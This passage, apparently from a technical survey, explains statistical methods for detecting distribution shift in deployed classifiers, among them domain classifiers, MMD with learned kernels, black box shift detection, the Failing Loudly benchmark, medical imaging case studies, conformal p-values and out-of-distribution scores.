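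The best possible accuracy depends only on how far apart the distributions are. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) relates the largest achievable advantage over chance to the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. The best accuracy is 1/2 plus half this distance. In the toy pneumonia example, 26% of source patients and 50% of target patients have a shadow, so the distance is 0.24 and the best accuracy is 62%.

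A real classifier may perform much worse than the best possible one. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that near-chance accuracy may result from too little effort spent on training, so a negative result is weaker evidence when the classifier is poor. Accuracy can also mislead when the sample sizes are unequal. If 90% of the examples come from the source, a classifier that always answers "source" is right 90% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) avoids this by replacing accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a random target example gets a higher score than a random source example. The AUC is 1/2 under the null hypothesis whatever the sample sizes.

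### From the classifier's odds to the density ratio

A domain classifier also provides the importance weights q(x)/p(x) used to correct covariate shift. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that an example with input x comes from the target. If it was trained on n_P source and n_Q target examples, Bayes' rule gives the ideal value:

c(x) = n_Q q(x) / [n_P p(x) + n_Q q(x)]

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator, and rearranging gives the density ratio:

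q(x)/p(x) = (n_P/n_Q) × c(x)/(1 − c(x))

When the two samples are the same size, the ratio equals the classifier's odds. In the toy example, an ideal classifier gives a patient with a shadow a 66% probability of coming from the target, and the odds are 1.92, or 0.50/0.26. For a patient without a shadow, the probability is 40% and the odds are 0.68, or 0.50/0.74. The analyst gets both weights without estimating p(x) or q(x) separately, which would be very difficult for images.

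The weights require accurate probabilities, whereas the test requires only that the classifier perform better than chance. Small errors in the probabilities change the weights most where the classifier is nearly certain. For example, a probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, and a probability of 99.5% gives a weight of 199.

### Learned kernels

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, showed that the accuracy test is almost a special case of MMD. The distance of the accuracy from 1/2 equals the MMD for a kernel that depends only on whether the classifier assigns both examples to the source. This kernel ignores the classifier's confidence, so an example the classifier barely assigns to the source counts as much as an obvious one.

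Their own test keeps more of this information. A neural network turns each example into features, a Gaussian kernel compares them, and a second kernel on the raw inputs serves as a safeguard. They train the network on part of the data to maximize MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. This ratio largely determines the test's power in large samples. They then run a permutation test on the remaining data with the trained kernel fixed. Using the same data for both steps would invalidate the test unless they retrained the kernel for every shuffle.

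Liu and colleagues compared CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had later assembled for the same task. Image classifiers are less accurate on the newer set, but when its creators trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, they found no significant difference. Liu and colleagues also compared handwritten digits with computer-generated ones, and particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons. The table gives the share of trials in which each test found a difference. The Gaussian kernel's bandwidth was also tuned for power.

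| Data | Sample size | Gaussian kernel | Classifier accuracy | Learned kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 32% | 45% | 74% |
| Real and generated digits | 400 | 36% | 65% | over 99% |
| Particle collisions | 3,000 | 38% | 26% | 40% |

The learned kernel helped greatly with images but hardly at all with the collisions, which have only four variables. This fits the explanation that fixed kernels lose power because they treat all directions in the data alike. Learning the kernel only partly removes the difficulty, because the network has to find the relevant features from a limited training sample.

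### Tests on text and production data in 2026

Text samples often differ greatly in size, such as a long prompt and a short response from a language model. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, July 2026) proposed a test for this case. The test treats one sample as the reference and counts how often the nearest neighbours of reference points are also reference points. With 300 reference points and 100 others, the expected share under the null hypothesis is 299/399, or 75%, and a higher share indicates a difference. On simulated data, the test was the best of five at detecting a change in variance, but weaker than MMD for a change in mean. Its theoretical threshold was unreliable when comparing human-written scientific abstracts with abstracts by GPT-4. Shuffling the labels, as in a permutation test, brought the false-alarm rate back close to 5%.

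Also in 2026, Pullu and colleagues tested shift detection at a much larger scale, on a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They had first checked their code by reproducing published results from *Failing Loudly*. The table had no usable outcome, so they invented a label that was positive if a collection of products had any visual similarity to the item it was built around. To create drift, they replaced this rule for some rows, either gradually or suddenly, with one based on text similarity. Each row's inputs stayed the same, so the tests had to examine the label together with ten input columns.

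Exact MMD required too much computation for so many rows, so Pullu and colleagues approximated it with random Fourier features, which replaced the kernel's long feature list with 200 randomly chosen waves. Averaging these features over the reference rows and over a batch gives two lists of 200 numbers, and the squared distance between them approximates MMD². Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, and each batch of about 2.75 million rows took under three seconds.

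Under strong drift, which changed 5 to 10% of the labels in the stream, this test flagged 80.4% of the batches with drift and 3.2% of those without. It detected sudden drift most reliably, in 95% of the affected batches, and gradual drift in 71%. The false positives amount to one batch per run, apparently one in which the product collections really were larger and less similar than usual. The false positive rate is optimistic because Pullu and colleagues set the threshold using some of the same drift-free batches. They also ran each scenario only once.

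Per-column KS tests flagged every batch, with or without drift. Two columns contained identifiers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values, and the tests compared the first 10,000 reference rows with the first 20,000 rows of each batch. The KS statistic between these samples was about 0.20 for the identifiers, whether or not there was drift, and about 0.06 for the label. At these sample sizes, a statistic of about 0.02 is significant even after a Bonferroni correction. The tests detected a real difference, but it came from how the table was sampled and ordered. The experiment does not separate the effect of the identifiers from that of the unequal sampling, so removing the identifier columns might not be enough.

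Exact MMD on random subsets of 3,000 rows also flagged 98% of the drift-free batches. Pullu and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they re-estimated the bandwidth for each batch, but they did not confirm it. The random-feature test had the advantage of a threshold based on the table's ordinary variation.

When the drift changed only 0.3 to 0.6% of the labels, the random-feature test flagged none of the affected batches. Pullu and colleagues tried no strengths between these and the mildest strong scenario, which changed 5% of the labels, so the smallest drift the test could detect lies in that range.

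## A trained classifier as shift detector, from 2018

A deployed X-ray classifier already turns an image with thousands of pixels into a few numbers. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues showed that under label shift these numbers are enough to detect a change in class proportions and estimate the new ones. They called the detection method black box shift detection (BBSD) because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

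### Recovering class proportions from predictions

Let ŷ be the class the model predicts. Under label shift, the model flags the same share of ill patients in source and target, and the same share of healthy ones. In symbols, q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y), and summing over the true classes gives

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The developer can find q(ŷ) by counting predictions in the unlabelled batch, and p(ŷ|y) by running the model on held-out labelled source examples. Only q(y) is unknown. The p(ŷ|y) values form the class-conditional confusion matrix C, whose column for each true class lists how often the model makes each prediction. The vector of target prediction frequencies therefore equals C times the vector of target class proportions, so multiplying the frequencies by the inverse of C recovers the proportions.

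With two classes, this reduces to a simple formula:

share ill = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the toy pneumonia model, the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 10%. If the model flags 50% of a batch, the estimated share of ill patients is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 50%. The formula also applies to the hospital whose model flagged 0.1% of patients until January and then 5%. If that model flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of those without, the true rate in January is about 8.3%. This is above the 5% flagged because the model misses 40% of the ill patients.

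The method requires label shift, and every class in the target must also occur in the source. The confusion matrix must be invertible, which means no two sets of class proportions produce the same prediction frequencies. With two classes, such as ill and healthy patients, the model only has to flag the two groups at different rates. The model can be inaccurate or biased, since the matrix accounts for its errors.

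Lipton and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the model predicts each class more often for its own members than for those of any other class. This is sufficient for two or three classes, but not always for four. Suppose a model recognizes each of four classes 40% of the time. It mistakes classes 1 and 2 for each other 10% of the time, does the same with classes 3 and 4, and makes every other mistake 25% of the time. The model then makes each prediction 25% of the time on a batch split evenly between classes 1 and 2, and also on a batch split evenly between classes 3 and 4. The developer can check for this problem before release, because the matrix depends only on source data.

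A weak model makes the estimate less precise. If the toy model flags 500 of 1,000 patients, the standard error of that share is 1.6 percentage points, and dividing by 0.8 gives 2 points for the estimated share of ill patients. A model that flags 60% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones would divide a similar error by 0.3, giving about 5 points. With many classes, the corresponding divisor is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues proved that the squared error of the estimated weights q(y)/p(y) is at most proportional to the inverse square of that singular value, and suggested using the singular value to choose among classifiers.

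If a class is so rare that the model never predicts it, its row in the matrix contains only zeros and the matrix cannot be inverted. Averaging the model's probabilities instead of counting its predictions may solve this, or the developer can merge classes. Sampling error can also produce impossible estimates. If the toy model flags 8% of a batch, the formula gives an illness rate of −2.5%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before using the weights to retrain a model.

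After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that the basic idea had already appeared in epidemiology in 1966 and in later work on classification. Their contribution was to prove error bounds and apply the method to inputs with very many variables, such as images.

### From estimate to detector

If C is invertible, equal prediction frequencies imply equal class proportions. Under label shift, the developer can therefore test whether the class proportions have changed by testing whether the prediction frequencies have. The test compares single numbers instead of images.

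Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after removing some of the fives from the source. With half the fives removed, a KS test on the outputs of a small neural network had more power than a kernel test on the images. Its power was close to that of a test that compared the true labels directly, which would be impossible in practice. Training the network longer increased the power further.

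A change in the distribution of a fixed model's outputs is evidence of a shift even if label shift does not hold, because the same distribution of inputs must produce the same distribution of outputs. However, the estimate of class proportions can be wrong if label shift does not hold. In the toy example, the formula gives 50% ill under all three explanations, but the true share is 36% under covariate shift and 30% under the mixed shift.

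Lipton and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a shift is label shift. The developer reweights the source examples by the estimated q(y)/p(y) and compares their features with those of the batch. A difference larger than sampling error would rule out label shift. In the toy example, however, the check finds no difference in any of the three cases, because the only input is the presence of a shadow and the weights were chosen to match its frequency.

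### The Failing Loudly benchmark

The proofs do not say how well a classifier's outputs reveal other kinds of shift. Rabanser and colleagues examined this in *Failing Loudly*, mainly with MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each dataset has ten classes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. They left the source images unchanged and altered the test images in several ways:

- Adversarial changes are small perturbations of the pixels, calculated to make a classifier err.
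- A knock-out removes some of the images of one class.
- Gaussian noise adds random variation to the pixels, at three strengths.
- Image changes rotate, move and enlarge the pictures, also at three strengths. The medium strength uses rotations of up to 40 degrees.
- One combination applies medium image changes to half the pictures and also knocks out part of a class.
- Another keeps only one class and applies medium image changes to some of its pictures.

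This makes ten shifts, counting each strength separately. Rabanser and colleagues applied each shift to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images and repeated every comparison on five random splits of the data. The result for each shift at a given sample size is therefore based on 30 comparisons.

They compared the raw pixels with several ways of reducing an image to fewer numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the 32 combinations of pixels that vary most, while a random projection uses 32 random combinations. They also used a trained and an untrained autoencoder, a neural network designed to compress an image to 32 numbers and reconstruct it. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify the source images, and used either its predicted class or its softmax outputs, the ten probabilities it assigns to the classes. Finally, they trained a domain classifier on half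 the data and measured its accuracy on the other half.

For representations with several numbers, they ran a KS test on each number with a Bonferroni correction, and separately an MMD test on all the numbers together. They compared predicted classes with a chi-squared test, which checks whether category counts differ by more than chance, and tested the domain classifier's accuracy against 50%. All tests used the 5% level. The target samples contained 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 images, but the MMD test used at most 1,000 because of the computation it requires. The table shows the average share of shifts detected.

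| Representation and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| PCA, KS | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection, KS | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Predicted class, chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier, accuracy | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
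| Softmax outputs, MMD | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |

KS tests on the softmax outputs did best overall, even though most of these shifts violate the label shift assumption. Using only the predicted class was much less effective, because it discards changes in the model's confidence. The domain classifier was weak with small samples, partly because half the data was needed for training.

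The averages conceal large differences between shifts. The next table compares KS tests on softmax outputs with the best MMD variant.

| Shift | Softmax, 100 images | Softmax, 1,000 | Softmax, 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 3% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% | 30% |
| Large noise | 63% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Small image change | 30% | 70% | 93% | 63% |
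| Medium image change | 67% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Large image change | 70% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Adversarial | 43% | 83% | 90% | 40% |
| Knock-out | 7% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Image change and knock-out | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| One class and image change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tests also detected a shift that nobody had simulated, between MNIST's official training and test sets, which are supposed to be split at random. The domain classifier's most confident cases included many sixes, and the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Rabanser and colleagues judged this shift harmless to the digit classifier.

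### Why testing the outputs helps

Having fewer variables does not fully explain the advantage of softmax outputs. PCA and random projections cut thousands of pixels to 32 numbers, yet with 1,000 images they detected about as many shifts as KS tests on the raw pixels. Softmax outputs also concentrate information about the classes in a few numbers.

The knock-out illustrates this. Zeros make up about a tenth of MNIST. If they are all removed, the KS statistic for any number computed from the images can be at most about 0.10 in large samples, because the other images stay the same. It reaches 0.10 only if the number separates zeros from all other digits. The probability a good model assigns to "zero" does this almost perfectly, but no single pixel does. With 1,000 images in each sample, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.08 for ten outputs and 0.10 for 784 pixels. Tests on the outputs should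 therefore usually detect the missing class, while tests on the pixels should usually miss it.

The same calculation explains the low detection rates in the table. Removing half the zeros reduces their share from 10% to 5.3%, so even a perfect classifier gives a KS statistic of about 0.047. This is large enough to detect with 10,000 images, where the threshold is about 0.025, but not with 1,000. Removing a tenth of the zeros gives a statistic of 0.009, which is too small to detect at either size. A test that detected only complete removal with 1,000 images, and both complete and half removal with 10,000, would have detection rates of 33% and 67%. The observed rates were 40% and 70%.

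In October 2026, Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark, using KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the method. With 1,000 images, neither KS method detected more than 27% of knock-outs on MNIST or 13% on CIFAR-10, as the calculation for pixels would suggest. MMD detected 60% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10.

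Adversarial changes were the hardest to find. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, neither KS method detected any, and MMD detected 7%. These perturbations barely alter the distribution of any pixel but are designed to change the classifier's output. In the original benchmark, the test on softmax outputs detected 25 of 30 adversarial shifts (83%) across MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it found at least 10 of the 15 on CIFAR-10. Pullu and colleagues did not rerun the softmax test or the domain classifier, so their results support the benchmark's baselines but not its ranking of the best method.

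### Changes that the outputs hide

A classifier gives many different images the same output, so a shift can change the images without changing the distribution of outputs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that such shifts are easy to construct but speculated that they would be very rare unless someone produced them deliberately.

Two changes can also cancel out in the model's predictions. Suppose the number of ill patients in the toy example falls from 200 to 100 per 1,000, while new scanners raise the share of healthy patients with a spurious shadow from 10% to 19%. The model flags 90 ill patients and about 170 healthy ones, the same total of 260 as before. A test on its predictions has no power against this mixed shift, however large the batch.

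Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed an exact example for two public chest X-ray models. Each model converts an image into a list h of 1,024 features, then computes its outputs as Wh + b, where the weight matrix W and the vector b are fixed. Adding a vector δ to the features leaves every output the same if Wδ = 0. Many such vectors exist because the models have far fewer outputs than features.

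They applied changes of this kind to each model at three sizes. An MMD test on 64 principal components of the features detected all six changes, whereas a test on the outputs detected none. The outputs changed by no more than rounding error. Across 30 ordinary image alterations, such as blur or changed brightness, with 200 images per sample, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Both tests raised few false alarms on unaltered images. These results cast doubt on the idea that hidden shifts are very rare, although the alterations were artificial.

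Feature tests can miss changes too. When Badea and colleagues moved the features only in directions outside the 64 retained components, the feature test detected none of six changes. In two further networks, they chose feature changes that shifted every output by a constant. The output test detected all four of the larger changes, while the feature test detected none. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) found that output tests detected changes in disease rates well but missed changes in patients' sex and many changes of scanner. One response is to monitor both outputs and features, as in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which describes a monitor with a KS test on a classifier's scores and an MMD test on its internal features.

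### Retinal images

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three methods on 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. The monitored model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Its sensitivity for cases that need referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so a change in the ethnic mix of patients could change its overall sensitivity.

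The methods were a domain classifier, an MMD test with a learned kernel, and KS tests on the grading model's softmax outputs. The source contained all usable images, while the target contained only one subgroup, such as patients with other eye diseases or images of merely adequate quality. No target image was unusual on its own, because the source contained similar ones.

The domain classifier performed best. With 500 images from each distribution for training and 500 for testing, it always detected the shifts in image quality and in other eye diseases. The softmax test also always detected other eye diseases, with only 100 test images, but it was less reliable for image quality. Only the domain classifier detected a target consisting entirely of women. Doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, and the classifier could not with 1,000 training images, but with 30,000 it detected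 the shift in 79% of trials.

This ranking differs from the one in *Failing Loudly*, where the domain classifier detected only 51% of shifts with 1,000 target images, half of them used for training. Koch and colleagues used the same number of images for the shifts that their domain classifier always detected, so sample size alone cannot explain the difference. The 51% is an average that includes shifts that affected only a tenth of the images or added barely visible noise, whereas every target image in the retinal study came from the chosen subgroup. Koch and colleagues also compared the domain classifier's average scores in the two samples, which preserves information about its confidence that accuracy leaves out. In their view, the softmax test works when a shift systematically changes the grading model's predictions, as other eye diseases plausibly do.

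The domain classifier's success also depended on the network architecture. For the shift in image quality, with 1,000 training images and 500 test images, a ResNet-50 detected the shift in every trial, but a network with four convolutional layers detected it in 18% of trials. The softmax test requires no training on target data, so a developer can start using it with the first batch, while a domain classifier first needs enough images to train on.

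### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

Most of these shifts were simulated. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real one, caused by the COVID-19 pandemic. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. They applied MMD to the outputs of a classifier that predicted 14 findings from each image, to 512 features from an autoencoder, and to both together.

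To look for the effect of the pandemic, they repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods. The combined test detected a shift after the first wave began and another after it ended, each with a delay, partly because a window has to fill with new images before the test can find a difference. The classifier's average AUC across the findings remained stable throughout.

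The test did not show what had changed. COVID-19 brought a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage, but patients with other diseases also stopped coming to the hospital. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing over the years, so an isolated small p-value would be weak evidence. The alarms are more convincing because they followed known changes in the hospital's patients.

In a second experiment, they added patients from particular groups to one of two samples of 4,000 images. The combined test detected a change when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the sample, but for patients over 65 it needed an extra 30%. This may be partly because young patients were only 6% of the original population, so an extra 5% nearly doubled their share, while patients over 65 already made up 62%. But rarity does not explain everything, because the test was more sensitive to extra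 inpatients, the largest patient class, than to extra outpatients.

The output test was nearly as sensitive as the combined one in these experiments. It might have been more sensitive with KS tests instead of MMD, since KS tests detected more shifts from softmax outputs in *Failing Loudly*. But the two classifiers differ, and Kore and colleagues did not try KS tests.

Sample size mattered greatly. The combined test gave a p-value below 5% for an increase in the share of men only with 4,000 images, and only once an extra 40% of the sample was male. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 10%, even when the extra men made up half the sample. A large hospital system may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small provider may need months, by which time the model has already been used on all those patients.

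## Testing a batch and testing a single input, from 2019

A small clinic that needs months to collect enough X-rays for a two-sample test may prefer to check each X-ray as it arrives. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection decides whether a single input is unlike the training data. It detects different things than a batch test does, even though it resembles a batch test with a batch of one.

### Two null hypotheses

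The null hypothesis of a batch test is that the whole batch comes from the source distribution P, while in OOD detection it is that a single input x comes from P. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst computes a score for x and rejects the null hypothesis if the score falls below a threshold. A single input can be unusual, but the analyst needs a batch to estimate how often each kind of input occurs.

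Suppose 20% of source patients are old, and 50 of the 100 patients in a new batch are old. If nothing had changed, the share of old patients in the batch would have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points. The observed 50% is 7.5 standard errors above 20%, so a batch test would easily detect the change. A detector that examines patients one at a time would miss it, because an old patient is not unusual when one source patient in five is old.

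Suppose a fault turns five images in a batch of 10,000 completely black. Five images can change the cumulative distribution of any number computed from each image by at most 5/10,000, or 0.0005. The KS threshold for two samples of 10,000 is about 0.019, nearly 40 times as large. Batch tests in *Failing Loudly* were weak even when a shift altered 10% of the images, and this fault alters 0.05%. Scoring each image separately could still identify all five.

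### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability that the classifier already in operation assigns to its predicted class. An input counts as OOD if this probability is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

A classifier's maximum probability is not a trustworthy measure of confidence by itself. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its maximum probability averaged 91%. The maximum probability still separated noise from digits fairly well, because real digits usually received even higher values.

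Researchers usually report two error measures:

- The AUROC is the AUC under another name, here comparing normal inputs with OOD ones. If three normal images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 and two OOD images score 0.80 and 0.60, the normal image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.
- The FPR95 sets the threshold so that the detector is right about 95% of one group, usually the normal inputs, and gives the share of the other group that it gets wrong. A useless score has an FPR95 of 95%.

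Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. For a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was only 61% when the out-of-distribution text came from weblogs, which resemble newspapers more than tweets do.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. A detector that accepts 95% of normal images and catches all five black ones would also flag about 500 normal images, so only 1% of its alarms would be correct.

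### Typicality tests on small groups

Glow, a generative model that estimates p(x) directly, assigns higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images even when it is trained on CIFAR-10, so a low likelihood is not a reliable sign of an OOD input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that this happens because the most probable inputs are not the typical ones. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 variables, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about √3,072, or 55, from it, so an input at the mean would be extremely unusual.

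Their typicality test therefore flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a group of M inputs, the statistic is

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew groups of M held-out source images and found the value that only 1% of the groups exceeded. The table gives the share of groups that the test flagged when the generative model was Glow.

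| Training images | Test images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Printed letters (NotMNIST) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test flagged no more than 2% of groups from the training distributions. But larger groups did not always help. With PixelCNN, a different generative model trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of the groups of printed letters even at M = 25, because the likelihoods of letters and clothing were almost the same. An MMD test that used the same model flagged every group of 10, so the images contained evidence of a difference that the average likelihood did not reflect.

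*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) objects that inputs rarely arrive in groups that are entirely normal or entirely OOD. The objection is fair for a mixed stream of patients, but less so for a new scanner that affects every image it takes.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any score into a test with a known false-alarm rate. The analyst sets aside n source examples as a calibration set, which must play no part in training the detector, and computes their scores. If low scores mean unusual inputs, the p-value of a new input is

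p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1)

If four of the 999 calibration images score as low as the new image or lower, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The method works because a new source image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A poor scoring function reduces the test's power but does not increase its false alarm rate.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied testing many inputs against one calibration set. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, rather than the false-alarm rate of each test. The analyst sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the false discovery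 rate at or below α on average over calibration sets.

A conformal p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images, so detecting rare faults requires a large calibration set. To flag exactly the five black images among 10,000 with a false discovery rate of 10%, their p-values must be at most 5 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.00005. This requires about 20,000 calibration images, no matter how unusual the five images look.

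The same p-values can also be combined to test a batch. In Fisher's method, the analyst adds up −2 log p over the m inputs and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. This assumes the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If that set contains too few unusual examples, the p-values of all new inputs tend to be too small.

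The correlation between any two inputs' p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but the combined effect grows with the number of inputs. By the large-sample formula of Bates and colleagues, with 1,000 calibration examples, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% stays close to 5% for 10 inputs but rises to 20.5% for 3,000. At 3,000 inputs, the rate is about 72% or higher for a tenth of calibration sets. Their correction divides the total's distance from its expected value, 2m, by √(1 + m/n). This restores the 5% rate on average, though not for every calibration set. They also developed adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but give the test somewhat less power.

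Bates and colleagues tested both uses on real data with an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector. On a dataset of digits, it detected 42% of individual outliers at a false discovery rate of 20%. When they tested groups of ten, with outliers making up half of each affected group, it detected 97% of the affected groups at a stricter rate of 10%. On mammography data, it detected 18% of individual outliers and 60% of affected groups. Group testing had more power, but it does not identify which members of a flagged group are outliers.

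### What averaging loses

Averaging scores over a batch reveals small changes in many inputs but can miss large changes in a few. Suppose higher scores mean more unusual images, and scores for ordinary images follow a standard normal distribution. In a batch of 10,000, the average has a standard error of 0.01. If every score rises by 0.1, the average moves by 10 standard errors, although no single image stands out. If five corrupted images have scores of 6, the average rises by only 0.003, or 0.3 standard errors.

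The maximum score, by contrast, is better at detecting a single extreme input than a small shift in every input. Only about 5% of normal batches of this size contain a score above 4.4, so a score of 6 is clear evidence of a change, but adding 0.1 to every score hardly affects the maximum.

An average also misses changes that cancel out, such as when half the images become stranger and the other half more ordinary. Comparing the whole distribution of scores catches these changes. A KS test on the likelihoods flagged 89% of groups of 25 CIFAR-10 images under a model trained on ImageNet, the hardest case in the table of typicality results, while the test based on the average flagged 74%.

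Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, worked out when a test fails if it combines all the evidence in one sum. In their model, n scores are standard normal except for a small share with a higher mean. Fisher's method, which uses such a sum, cannot detect the altered scores in large samples if their number grows more slowly than √n and their mean is at most √(2 log n). For 10,000 scores, these limits are roughly 100 altered scores and a mean of 4.3.

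They proposed a test based on an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who called it higher criticism. At each significance level α, the analyst counts the p-values at or below α and measures how many standard errors the count is above the expected number. The test uses the largest excess across levels. In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million scores were altered to have a mean of about 2.04. These scores move the overall average by only 2 standard errors, and a score of 2 is common among normal inputs. Above 4.07, however, only about 24 normal scores are expected, and the altered scores add about 21, an excess of more than four standard errors. The evidence is strongest at about twice the mean of the altered scores, where normal scores are very rare.

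*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also replaces averaging with counting. A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low should answer a predictable share of source inputs. The method calculates bounds on this share for several confidence thresholds and signals a shift when the share in a window of new inputs repeatedly violates them.

### A comparison on aerial images

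In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (November 2026), Almansour and Tonguz compared tests on windows of images with scores for single images. They trained three classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and applied them to two others, which differed in location and in how the images were taken. On the UC Merced collection, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for a ResNet-18 and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a vision transformer.

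They ran eight window-level tests on the classifiers' internal features, with windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. For the ResNet-18 on UC Merced, detection rates generally rose with window size, but by different amounts. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap, had a high detection rate even with 16 images. A Hellinger distance test had a low rate in small windows. The six single-image scores did only moderately well, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.77 and FPR95 values from 83% to 88%.

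Much of this difference could come from pooling alone. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.77 means that shifted images score about one standard deviation away from normal ones on average. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the score would then detect about 28% of single shifted images, while its average over 16 shifted images would detect the shift more than 99% of the time. If only one of the 16 images had shifted, the average would detect it about 8% of the time, only slightly above the 5% false-alarm rate.

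The single-image scores took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds to compute. A window-level test must also wait for its window to fill, and Almansour and Tonguz left this delay out of their measurements because it depends on the application. A drone that takes one picture a second needs about a minute to fill a window of 64. Their detection rate counts alarms only in shifted windows, so it does not measure how often a test would raise false alarms.

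### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such scores have a basic flaw, because users want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution and the scores measure something else. The maximum softmax probability measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose. Other scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, is the distance to the nearest class average relative to the spread of the features.

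An input can be OOD even when the model is confident about it and its features are close to those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. A model can also be uncertain about a normal input. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and uncertainty scores separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, common uncertainty scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

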